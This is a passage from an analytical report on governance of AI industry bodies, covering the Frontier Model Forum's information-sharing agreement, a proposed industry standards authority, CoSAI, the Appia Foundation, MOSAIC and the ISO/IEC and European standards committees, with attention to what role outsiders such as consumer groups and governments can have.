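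- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including signs of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are skills that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, improving safeguards and designing safety tests. If Google found a jailbreak that also worked on Anthropic's models and shared it with Anthropic, Anthropic could repair its safeguards or add the jailbreak to its tests, but it could not use the information in a sales campaign against Google.

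The exchange is confidential, and the Forum's public descriptions omit the confidentiality terms. None of the nine uses clearly covers warning someone outside the membership. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a member that learned of a flaw from a competitor could alert a hospital that relied on the affected model.

In its first year, members shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used the material to write guidance and build test data for requests that could serve either research or an attack. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gives no example of a repaired product or count of the items shared. Outsiders have little else to judge the scheme by except the Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing*, which lists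 three updates from March 2025 to May 2026.

The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that broad sharing buries useful warnings among trivial ones, and that information should go to the people who can fix the fault. This is a sound reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak from a large group of observers. It doesn't explain the lack of yearly totals for each of the three categories, since those totals would not help an attacker.

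An outsider looking for incident reports would find the Forum less useful than SAFE. The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a public authority after a serious event. It argues that near misses and early signs of trouble belong in voluntary channels. If governments accept that division, the authority will hear about serious events, but companies will share near misses only among themselves. Admitting observers to the voluntary channel would then be one of the few ways for the public to learn about near misses.

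The Forum also wants companies that must report incidents to help define what counts as an incident. It recommends no similar role for people harmed by incidents. A consumer group that wanted to influence those definitions would have to approach the public authority.

### The exchange on copied models

In April 2026, it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is adversarial when somebody does this to another company's model in breach of that company's terms. Safety and commercial interests overlap in this use of the Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

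The companies have a safety argument against unauthorised distillation. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, explains that a copy can reproduce the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also stand to lose money, because cheap copies undercut their prices. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs them billions of dollars a year in profit.

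This makes the agreement's limits hard to apply. A list of accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests helps to stop a dangerous copy and also to keep out a cheaper competitor. Members may use it "for safety and security purposes only", but nobody outside the Forum can check whether they comply. An observer could ask to see a company's recorded uses of the list without seeing the accounts on it.

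Accounts differ on how far the exchange has gone. The April report describes it as limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. According to Legis1's account of the June hearing, Meserole said antitrust limits had prevented even basic conversations in the industry about how to counter the practice. Both could be true if the companies pass on signs of an attack but do not discuss a common response.

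### The ways into the Forum

The Forum's documents and Meserole's testimony describe six routes for outsiders. For each, the table shows separately what an outsider could get and who decides whether to grant it.

| Route | What it offers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Technical reports and guidance that anyone can read | The Forum chooses what to publish |
| Research funding | A share of more than $10 million for AI security research and evaluations | The Forum allocates the money |
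| Workshops | Discussion with members, who must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities | The Forum; its membership terms give outsiders no place |
| Advisers | A voice in strategy through the advisory board promised in 2023 | The Forum, if the board exists |
| Contact with government institutes | Voluntary briefings by developers, including to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Each company and the agency concerned |
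| The information exchange | A planned pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier companies | The Forum and its members |

The Forum offers all of these at its own discretion. Reading its publications comes closest to a right, because nobody has to ask, but the Forum could stop publishing without breaking any rule that an outsider could enforce. Research funding supports work that might otherwise not happen, but it makes a watchdog that accepts it somewhat less independent.

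Most government contact with developers does not go through the Forum. Developers deal with the Center individually, so an agency can learn about one company's model without learning what the companies tell each other. The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose website carries slides from the Forum on the sharing scheme. The Institute therefore has some contact with the Forum, but the slides describe the scheme in general terms and are not evidence that the Institute has access to what the companies share.

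The Forum is exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Before an agency joined, it would need to settle when sensitive information that companies volunteer to it could become public, which Meserole asked Congress to clarify. Until that is clear, companies may hesitate to speak in front of an official whose notes a journalist could request. The Forum also worries that taking part in an exchange could trigger a legal duty to report, and predicts that companies would then "rationally limit what they share".

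Civil society has a weaker position. The Forum includes it in its mandate and in its definition of information sharing, but a table in its 2026 brief lists only industry, researchers and government as the actors. The Forum's expansion plans begin with other companies and mention governments next. The Forum warns that the institutions now taking shape will be hard to change under the pressure of a major incident, so rights groups have reason to ask for a defined role before the pilot sets a precedent.

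### From Hassabis's proposal to the Authority

The plan for a standards authority began with an essay that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wanted an American organisation to test the most powerful models before the public could use them. According to ETV Bharat, the US government would support the organisation, which would be either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes him as writing that the testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

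OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks and that they started before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call to slow down AI development.

By the end of the month, the three companies were planning a body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Authority would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The plan did not define the Authority's enforcement powers, and Stan had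 not independently verified the report.

The companies were also considering whether the Authority should test models itself. Industry insiders complain that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the expertise and money to do this well. An industry body could supply both. But the same companies would then fund the Authority, help write the tests, submit the models and choose who certified the auditors. Someone outside the companies would need to see at least the results of failed tests.

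Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American rights group, told Rubio-Licht that the outside evaluators companies have promised to admit can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a channel for reporting failed safety checks to outsiders and a duty to correct the faults. An observer at the Authority could receive those reports, but the duty would have to come from the Authority's members or from law.

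As of December 2026, the companies appear not to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. The two people they had approached to be chief executive, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, had both worked on technology policy in the White House. Either would know how government works, but hiring a former official does not give the government a say in the body's decisions.

Hassabis has since moved from running Google's AI work, a role he left in August, to chairing Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December, he backed AI principles that King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace, saying that such questions "cannot be left to technologists alone". The principles are not meant to shape regulation and do not fill the gap in the plan for the Authority.

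### A place for governments and the public

No published account of the Authority mentions observer status for a government, a foreign institution or a civil-society group. The failure of the executive order explains the lack of federal oversight but not the lack of observers, whom the three companies could admit by adding a clause to the charter, without White House approval.

Foreign governments have reason to ask for an observer seat. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a call that 22 leaders signed on 21 September for mandatory testing, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign. If the Authority became the main place where American developers agreed on tests, countries that use those developers' models would depend on decisions they had no part in. By late November, an alliance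 of 58 legislators from 36 countries had made a similar complaint about the position of countries without large AI laboratories.

Access that depends on goodwill can also end for reasons unrelated to the companies. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. An observer clause would not have overridden the block, but it might have entitled the institute to receive the Authority's general findings while the block lasted, if the block covered only the models.

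Austin argues on behalf of the public more broadly that whatever structure emerges must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if that meant slower development. The poll is good evidence that people want somebody other than the developers to set standards, but it does not show whether they would accept a private body with observers as "independent".

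### FINRA without its supervisor

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. FINRA is an attractive model because it does work that a government agency might otherwise do, but it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Authority would have no equivalent supervisor. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the Commission supervises it.

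A supervisor can do more than an observer after a disagreement. Suppose the Authority adopted a test for autonomous hacking that every member's model easily passed. An observer who thought the test too weak could object, and could publish the objection if the rules allowed. A supervisor with legal powers could order the Authority to write a harder test. Adding observers to a body like FINRA, but without the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing it, would therefore give the public better information but leave the companies in control.

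Some critics of the companies are also wary of a government regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Austin's account of the autumn, in which President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that slowed down, gives that position some support. An agency under such a president might press the Authority for weaker tests. Giving an official a vote would carry the same risk, but one government would find it harder to direct observers from several countries and institutions.

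### Cohere, Meta and the founders' replies

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made his "cartel" charge in a blog post two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but complains about who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reports.

The danger he describes is real even if the founders mean well. A required test with a hypothetical cost of $5 million would be a small expense for Google but a large one for a company of Cohere's size. The founders might choose the test because it is the most thorough and still put a competitor at a disadvantage. If customers or governments later insisted on the Authority's approval, the cost would become a barrier to entering the market. Scaling the test to a model's risk would reduce this problem without lowering the standard for dangerous models.

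However, Gomez runs an AI company, and his complaint is partly about competition among vendors. Giving Cohere a seat would make the Authority fairer to smaller developers, but it would not by itself represent patients, workers or anyone else the models affect. The two demands for participation need different remedies, so the founders could meet one and ignore the other.

Meta objects to joint standards in principle. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on them, and the company holds that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Yet Meta belongs to the Forum and signed its sharing agreement. It seems willing to learn about jailbreaks from its competitors but not to let them help decide when its models are safe. If Meta stayed out of the Authority, the Authority would have no agreed way to test Meta's models, and its observers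 would learn little about them.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have answered Gomez directly. They have responded to the general charge that they want to write their own rules, mainly by calling for public rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called on the US government to set formal standards and create a regulatory body. OpenAI also backed a bill that would require frontier labs to admit outside evaluators. At the UN Security Council, Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

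These statements are hard to reconcile with a plan that includes no outsiders, but the founders did ask for federal oversight before dropping it. Because they can decide who may attend their own meetings but can't create a federal agency, the charter will be better evidence of what they want.

### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or holding back products. Sharing information is often legal, but it becomes risky when it helps companies reach such an agreement or when a court could treat it as evidence of one.

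Three developers might meet to discuss a model that can break into power stations. If one describes a jailbreak that unlocks this ability and the others repair their safeguards, customers get safer products and lose nothing. If that developer then says it will hold back its next model until May and the others promise to do the same, three competitors have agreed to restrict what they sell, however good their reason may be. If they go on to discuss how much more to charge for models with better safeguards, the safety purpose offers little protection.

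The Forum's narrow categories and permitted uses help keep its members in the first situation. It would be harder for the Authority to stay in that situation, because a standard for testing before release can delay a product. Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test each other's unreleased models, which would show each developer what the others were about to sell. Testing by independent staff would avoid much of this disclosure, if the staff shared the safety results but kept the product details confidential.

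Members of Congress have tried to clear up the uncertainty. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Latta proposed an exemption for companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith and solely for security purposes. It would also cover exchanges made solely to coordinate measures, such as delay, that reduce those risks. A separate bill on antitrust law and sharing information about frontier risks went to the House Judiciary Committee after its introduction on 23 July, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026).

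The voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September also approves regular meetings on safety standards. Austin thinks this approval resembles a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could withdraw in practice by threatening to enforce the law against coordination it dislikes. Company lawyers would be unwise to treat it as an exemption.

An outside observer would reduce the legal risk only a little. If three companies agree to hold back their products, they have still made an agreement, even with a consumer group in the room. The observer might deter them from discussing prices or launch plans, and its notes could help show that a meeting kept to security. That evidence would matter more under Latta's proposal, in which protection depends on good faith and purpose. But most observers have no training in competition law, and a lawyer with the power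 to stop the discussion would be a better safeguard.

An observer from a competition agency would recognise a problem sooner, but the companies might mistake the observer's silence in a meeting for a promise that the agency will never investigate. The companies could ask for written guidance instead, as Meserole did in his testimony.

The risk to competition also depends on who the observers are. Admitting Cohere to the Authority's confidential discussions would answer part of Gomez's complaint but would add another competitor to the exchange. A patients' group or a foreign safety institute sells no models, so admitting one would not increase the number of companies able to coordinate their prices or releases. The founders therefore can't use competition law as a general reason to keep public-interest observers out, although they would still need rules to stop observers from passing one company's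 plans to another.

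## The Coalition for Secure AI and the Appia Foundation

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, which chooses which outsiders to involve, CoSAI lets anyone take part in its technical work, but it reserves most decisions for the organisations that fund it. It launched in July 2024 with 14 founding sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI* (2024). Meta has since joined. CoSAI is an "Open Project" of OASIS, a non-profit standards organisation, so it must follow OASIS's rules as well as its own.

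CoSAI's charter (2024) limits its work to security risks specific to AI, such as model theft, tampering with training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in a model's input. It leaves out bias, misinformation, hallucinations and abusive content. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), the governing board may clarify or narrow this scope but not widen it. A group that campaigns against biased hiring software therefore could not get bias added, even if every sponsor agreed.

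### Seats on the board and the steering committee

Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to CoSAI's governing board. The board approves official documents, controls the budget and decides which workstreams (drafting groups) exist. A technical steering committee below the board plans each workstream's work and oversees releases. The committee's rules give a seat to every founding sponsor and every "Premier" sponsor, the most expensive class (CoSAI, 2024).

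The board also appoints committee members from organisations that do not sponsor CoSAI. There must be at least two, and at most one for each active workstream. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* describes these seats as places for academic, non-profit and government bodies.

One of these non-sponsor members also has a voting seat on the governing board. CoSAI introduced this rule to stop any organisation from having two board votes, and it gives outsiders their only guaranteed vote there. But the sponsors influence who gets this seat, because their board appoints the non-sponsor members and a committee made up mostly of sponsors chooses which of them will fill it.

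The table combines the current prices in CoSAI's *Join Us* with the committee's rules. It leaves out the founding sponsors, which have a committee seat whatever they pay.

| Participant | Yearly dues | Board vote | Steering committee seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier sponsor | $70,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor with 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 | Yes | No automatic seat |
| Sponsor with 10 to 99 employees | $6,300 | Yes | No automatic seat |
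| University or local government agency | $1,300 | Yes | No automatic seat |
| Contributor who is not a sponsor | None | No | Only if the board appoints them |

A consumer group with 30 employees could buy a vote on CoSAI's board equal to Google's for $6,300. It might pay only $1,300, a rate CoSAI has advertised for any non-profit, although in the current price list it is listed only for non-profit trade associations. By comparison, a guaranteed board seat at the Linux Foundation's project for AI agents costs $350,000.

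However, sponsorship would make the group a voting member, and it would presumably no longer qualify for a non-sponsor seat on the steering committee. Some groups would be worse off, because their board vote would be one among dozens, while steering committee members help plan what each workstream does.

OASIS's rules also allow a board to create non-voting seats for experts. A government agency that wanted to follow the board's discussions without endorsing its decisions could ask for one. CoSAI's rules for its steering committee do not mention such seats, so the agency would need the board's agreement.

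### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a consumer group's helpline keeps getting calls from people who learned months late that an attacker had tricked an AI shopping assistant into revealing their order histories. In October 2025, CoSAI published a framework for responding to AI incidents, and the group wants the next version to advise companies to warn affected customers in plain language within a week. CoSAI's scope includes leaks of confidential information, so the proposal would probably qualify.

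On Monday 1 March 2027, the group describes the problem in a comment on the workstream's public GitHub page, which requires no invitation or payment. To submit wording, the employee who writes it must sign a contributor licence agreement as an individual, and the group must sign another as an organisation. Both agree that anyone may reuse the text with credit, and both promise not to bring patent claims over their contribution against people who follow a formal specification that contains it. A consumer group with no patents gives up nothing by making this promise, but a vendor might.

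If the group submits its wording the same day, comments should stay open until at least 10 March, because CoSAI asks for seven working days on a major change. The maintainers, who edit the workstream's files, must evaluate and respond to the proposal. The Linux Foundation did not promise to respond to comments on the SAFE draft.

CoSAI uses "lazy consensus" at this stage, which means a change goes in if nobody objects. If a vendor objects, the maintainers must follow the technical consensus of the contributors, the committee and the board, but CoSAI has no formula for how much one objection counts.

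By 1 June, the workstream has finished the new version. Lazy consensus no longer applies, and the workstream's leads should secure agreement among the contributors before they pass the document on. The group's bargaining position is strongest at this stage, because it is one of the contributors whose agreement the leads want. One of the group's employees could also be a lead, since leads do not have to work for a sponsor.

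The steering committee and the board then have five days to review the document, and the committee votes on it. OASIS requires 14 days' notice to all contributors before the board begins deciding on an official release. If the notice goes out on 1 June, the board can begin on 15 June and reach a decision by consensus three days later. A formal electronic ballot would take at least seven days.

Suppose three sponsors sell shopping assistants and want the one-week deadline removed. They can withhold their consent on the board until the leads remove the deadline, unless the other sponsors outvote them. The group has no vote, but it can argue its case in public. OASIS tells boards to hold meetings that as many contributors as practical can attend, and to publish a note of the outcome. If the board shut the group out, the group could appeal to OASIS's administrator. A contributor who took part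 and lost the argument has no similar appeal under the rules.

Even then, nobody is allowed to delete the group's wording from the public record. The licence also lets the group publish its own version of the framework with the deadline restored, but that version would lack CoSAI's approval, and a company could easily ignore it.

To turn the framework into a formal specification, CoSAI would need its board's approval in an OASIS Special Majority Vote. Making it an OASIS standard would require a second such vote, three statements from organisations that have used the specification, and a public review. The group could bring up the deadline again at the review, but the sponsors would already have approved the text twice.

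### Who writes and who approves

CoSAI describes itself as having "open governance", and anyone may edit its texts, but vendors could still control their approval. CoSAI had more than 40 partner organisations when Meta joined, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*. If 40 sponsors took up their board seats, the non-sponsor representative would have one vote in 41, or about 2 per cent.

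The balance on the steering committee is only somewhat better. With four workstreams, at most four members can come from outside the sponsors. If only the 14 founding sponsors took up their seats, the committee would have 18 members, and a majority would be ten. The sponsors could pass a document without any outsider's support, but the outsiders would need votes from six sponsors. CoSAI also lists sponsors' employees as the chairs of both bodies, from Google and Cisco for the board and from IBM and Anthropic for the committee.

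In its review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) welcomed three more organisations to the committee: the software security group OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance. They probably hold non-sponsor seats. All three have deep technical expertise, but none is a consumer, labour or rights group. In October 2025, CoSAI's rules listed three workstreams and three non-sponsor seats. CoSAI now lists four workstreams, so there may be room for one more organisation.

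It is harder to tell who writes the documents. CoSAI's main GitHub page doesn't break down authors by employer, but OASIS's *Join an Open Project* states that most sponsors of OASIS projects have several employees contributing technically. A company may hold only one voting seat on CoSAI's steering committee, but the committee's rules don't limit how many of its employees may join a workstream. A consumer group that could spare one person for a few hours a week would often be outnumbered in the drafting as well.

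CoSAI could show fairly easily whether outsiders get their wording adopted. It could count accepted and rejected proposals each year, with separate figures for sponsors and others. It must keep a record of its contributors, and anyone who represents an organisation has to name that organisation in the licence agreement. Counting lines written would be less useful, because the one-week deadline in the invented case is a single sentence but matters more to customers than most of the framework.

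Until such figures exist, the evidence suggests that sponsors control what CoSAI approves and probably write much of it. Open drafting still limits them, because official technical discussion has to take place on public tools. A journalist or regulator could see that the deadline had been in the draft and who argued against it. An observer at CoSAI is also not bound by a secrecy agreement. The same openness makes the design a poor fit for confidential incident reports.

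### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to write shared specifications for checking AI systems against standards (Linux Foundation, 2026). Bodies such as ISO/IEC set requirements for AI, and Appia plans to turn these into criteria that an assessor can test. A company that passed could give its evidence to its customers. For example, if a bank bought a loan-scoring tool built on an OpenAI model, it could rely on OpenAI's evidence about the model and check only its own part of the system.

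This would save a lot of repeated testing, but a gap in the criteria would spread in the same way. If the specification for models included no test of how a model treats older people, the bank might assume someone had already checked. Loan applicants therefore have a strong interest in what the criteria include.

The Appia Foundation's 13 initial members are all companies. Four supply models, platforms or computing (Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), six use AI in fields such as payments and energy, two test or certify systems, and one is an insurer. This mix gives AI vendors less control than they have in the Frontier Model Forum, because companies that buy AI want tests that reveal its faults. None of the 13 represents the public, although Appia's director, Craig Shank, justified the foundation's work by pointing out that AI now makes decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's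 schools.

Appia has steering, general and contributor members. General members help shape the direction of all the work, while contributor members join the workstreams that matter most to them. Members write the specifications in working groups that any of them can join. Outsiders can read the results for free but must join Appia to help draft them, so Appia is less open than CoSAI at the drafting stage, where CoSAI is most open.

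Appia's website lists neither fees nor voting rules, but other projects of its host, the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, suggest what the rules might be. A steering committee governs each of the host's projects, according to the ToIP Foundation's *Steering Committee*. In ToIP, one of these projects, the committee decides on membership and the budget, creates working groups and approves official documents. In another project, the Joint Development Foundation lets general members join working groups but reserves steering committee seats for steering members. If Appia follows this pattern, a civil-society group in a lower membership class would be in much the same position as a CoSAI contributor, except that it would probably pay a fee.

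Appia plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society. It does not explain on its website who would choose the advisers, whether they would see drafts, or whether the members would have to respond to their advice. Outsiders cannot yet rely on this plan, or on the Frontier Model Forum's similar promise.

Timing is a more immediate problem. Appia tells companies that members are drafting the specifications now, and that the work of the coming months "will shape AI conformity for years". If the advisory board first meets after those months, it will comment on settled text. Appia could avoid this by sending the first drafts to a few outside groups before the board exists and promising to reply to them in writing.

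Regulators can also influence Appia without joining it. Appia accepts that passing its tests does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. A regulator that found the criteria too weak could refuse to accept the results as evidence, and the members would then have a commercial reason to improve the criteria. This gives a regulator more influence than a seat on an advisory board would. Consumer groups have no such power, so they have more need of a formal role.

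### A meeting of standards makers

A small organisation also has to choose where to spend its time. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names nine standards bodies and similar groups that the company takes part in, including CoSAI, Appia and the Frontier Model Forum. Few civil-society organisations have enough staff to take part in even three. A body that coordinated the nine groups' work might let outsiders influence several of them with less staff time.

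On 21 April 2026, the makers of several AI security standards met near Washington and formed a body called MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security, organised the meeting, according to MOSAIC. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, co-hosted it. The founding participants included CoSAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

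People from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Aspen Institute, universities and government also attended, and MOSAIC credits them with "helping prioritize the topics to focus on". This is an example of outsiders influencing an agenda without a vote, though the evidence is thin. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) confirms the date, the organiser and the presence of the ITU and the Aspen Institute, but lists them only as other stakeholders who took part. The meeting was by invitation and under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so people who did not attend cannot tell which topics the ITU supported or whether its support changed the order.

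The first topics included common definitions and alignment with the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Definitions are a good subject for an outsider with little time, because if CoSAI and the other founders adopted the same meaning of "safety" or "risk", one change of wording could reach all of their documents. But MOSAIC's participants remain fully independent, so any of them could help agree on a definition and then keep using its own.

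The ITU's role on the day does not seem to have given it any continuing right. The terms in OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the group's online home, allow non-member organisations to join discussions, make suggestions and apply for membership. A consumer group that nobody invited in April can now do the same, but it would be joining after the founders had chosen the first topics, and MOSAIC does not guarantee a reply to suggestions.

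Even here, the organisers cared about who ran the platform. On 7 May, Rob van der Veer, who led the meeting, asked OWASP's board to help set it up faster. He did not want other organisations to start rival platforms, and called the moment "OWASP's window of opportunity" (van der Veer, 2026, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*). OWASP is not an AI vendor and its rules favour openness, but as host it can influence what people see first and which suggestions stay open. The ITU and the Aspen Institute have no say over either.

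## Formal AI standards committees at ISO/IEC and in Europe

One of MOSAIC's first topics was alignment with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42. The committee's voting members are national standards bodies, and no company owns it. The American member, ANSI, also runs the secretariat. A second committee, JTC 21, belongs to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Company employees do much of the drafting in both committees, but national bodies appoint them and cast the votes. Both committees have longer and more precise rules for non-voting participants than the industry bodies do.

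### Three kinds of liaison

Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, an outside organisation can join a committee's work in one of three categories, none of which includes a vote.

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Non-profit membership organisations open to members worldwide or across a broad region | Intergovernmental organisations only | Non-profit organisations with relevant expertise |
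| Committee meetings | Takes part | Observes | Observes, if the committee expressly invites it |
| Committee documents | Yes | Yes | No general right; works inside one working group |
| Working groups | May appoint experts, who may also lead a group or project | No place | Full member, but cannot lead |
| Comments on drafts | Same treatment as a national body's | Same treatment as a national body's | No such right at committee level; contributes inside its working group |
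| New standards | May propose | May not propose | May not propose |

A consumer group cannot propose a new field of work at ISO/IEC, but one in category A can propose a new standard within SC 42's existing field. Committees must seek the backing of category A and B organisations for each document that interests those organisations. If an organisation refuses, the committee's leaders do not have to treat the refusal as sustained opposition.

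An expert sent to a working group by a category A organisation acts in a personal capacity, while a category C organisation's representative speaks for the organisation. A trade union's expert could therefore accept a compromise in the working group that the union later rejects in its written comments. Experts appointed by national bodies also act in a personal capacity, so a Microsoft employee appointed by the Irish standards body formally speaks for neither Microsoft nor Ireland.

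The conditions exclude some groups that might have a lot to contribute. A patients' association with members in only one country is not open "over a broad region", and even category C requires an organisation to have multinational aims. Such an association would have to go through its national standards body. But the convenor who leads a working group may invite a guest with relevant expertise to up to two meetings, which could be enough to present one set of evidence.

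### Admission, proposals and ballots

To join, an organisation sends an application to the chief executive's office at ISO or IEC. The office checks that the organisation meets the conditions and consults the national body of the country where it is headquartered. If that body objects, a management board decides what happens next. Otherwise the application goes to the committee, where two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve it.

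If 30 national bodies voted on a liaison application, 20 would have to approve it, so 11 could block it. The members therefore decide whether to admit an organisation that wants to criticise their drafts. They also review the liaison at least once a year, or at each plenary meeting if the committee meets less often. Either side must discuss ending the liaison with the other first, but the committee can then end it alone, and the rules list no grounds it must prove.

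The right to propose a standard under Category A is also limited. It guarantees a ballot, but the proposer has to find national bodies willing to provide experts. Suppose Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, proposed a standard on how companies should warn customers after an AI incident. It would have to name a project leader and supply at least an outline of the text. The national bodies would then normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting would have to approve the proposal, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour would have to promise experts. If 25 bodies approved it but only three promised experts, the project would fail unless Consumers International asked for a further ballot within two weeks and found two more bodies willing to provide experts.

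At the later ballots on the text itself, a draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the same 30 national bodies were the only voters, eight could block a draft with 73 per cent support, because the 27 per cent opposed would exceed the limit on votes against.

An organisation in liaison cannot vote, but it can help to build the minority against a draft. A negative vote counts only if technical comments come with it. A union or consumer group can write well-argued comments, which national bodies with few AI specialists may be glad to adopt. It has to do so before the final ballot, because after that the committee can no longer make technical changes.

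The ISO/IEC rules invite "parties" with sustained objections to use the appeals procedure, but the procedure mentions only national bodies and participating members. A liaison organisation would therefore need one of them to appeal on its behalf within eight weeks. One permitted ground for appeal is that a decision harms safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a draft must also raise a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work on the draft continues during the appeal.

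The publicity rules are stricter than CoSAI's. Journalists may not attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said or proposed there. A consumer group could presumably still publish its own position, but it could not tell its supporters which delegation had argued against it. CoSAI drafts in the open, so anyone can look up who argued against a proposal there.

### The organisations around SC 42

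ISO lists 25 organisations in category A for SC 42, none in category B and three in category C. Category A includes the European Commission and five multilateral institutions: the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Trade Organization. Category B is reserved for intergovernmental bodies, but none uses it, probably because category A offers more rights for the same admission vote.

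Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) have the clearest public-interest roles in category A, which also includes the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil-society organizations. Many of the others represent industries or technical professions, such as medical-device makers, robotics firms and engineers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Parliament and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies, are in category C.

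An organisation on the list does not necessarily send anyone. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites anonymous testimony from people who had worked in both committees that large technology companies were almost alone at the international level. Some public facts support this testimony. The investigation found that the chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led several working groups. The latest figures it could find for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, in which companies and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

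### Europe's four funded outsiders

European standards matter more to companies because some have legal effects. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard" that turns a law's general requirements into technical ones. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A maker of hiring software could show compliance with the AI Act another way, but following the standard would be the easiest.

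Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, gives four interests a right to representation in this work: small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU funds one organisation for each interest to take part. They are called the Annex III organisations, after the annex that sets out the criteria they must meet. They have no vote in JTC 21. The European Commission described their roles and average yearly grants in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

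| Organisation | Interest | Average yearly EU grant | Work in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all the working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussion |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |

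The grants cover all the standards these organisations work on, not only those about AI. ETUC receives the least but has one of the most active roles.

Working Group 2 drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. SBS therefore leads the drafting of some of the committee's main texts, although it has no vote. This is a stronger position than any the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE has offered an outsider. However, SBS represents small companies, some of which sell AI, so its role helps competition more than it helps workers or consumers.

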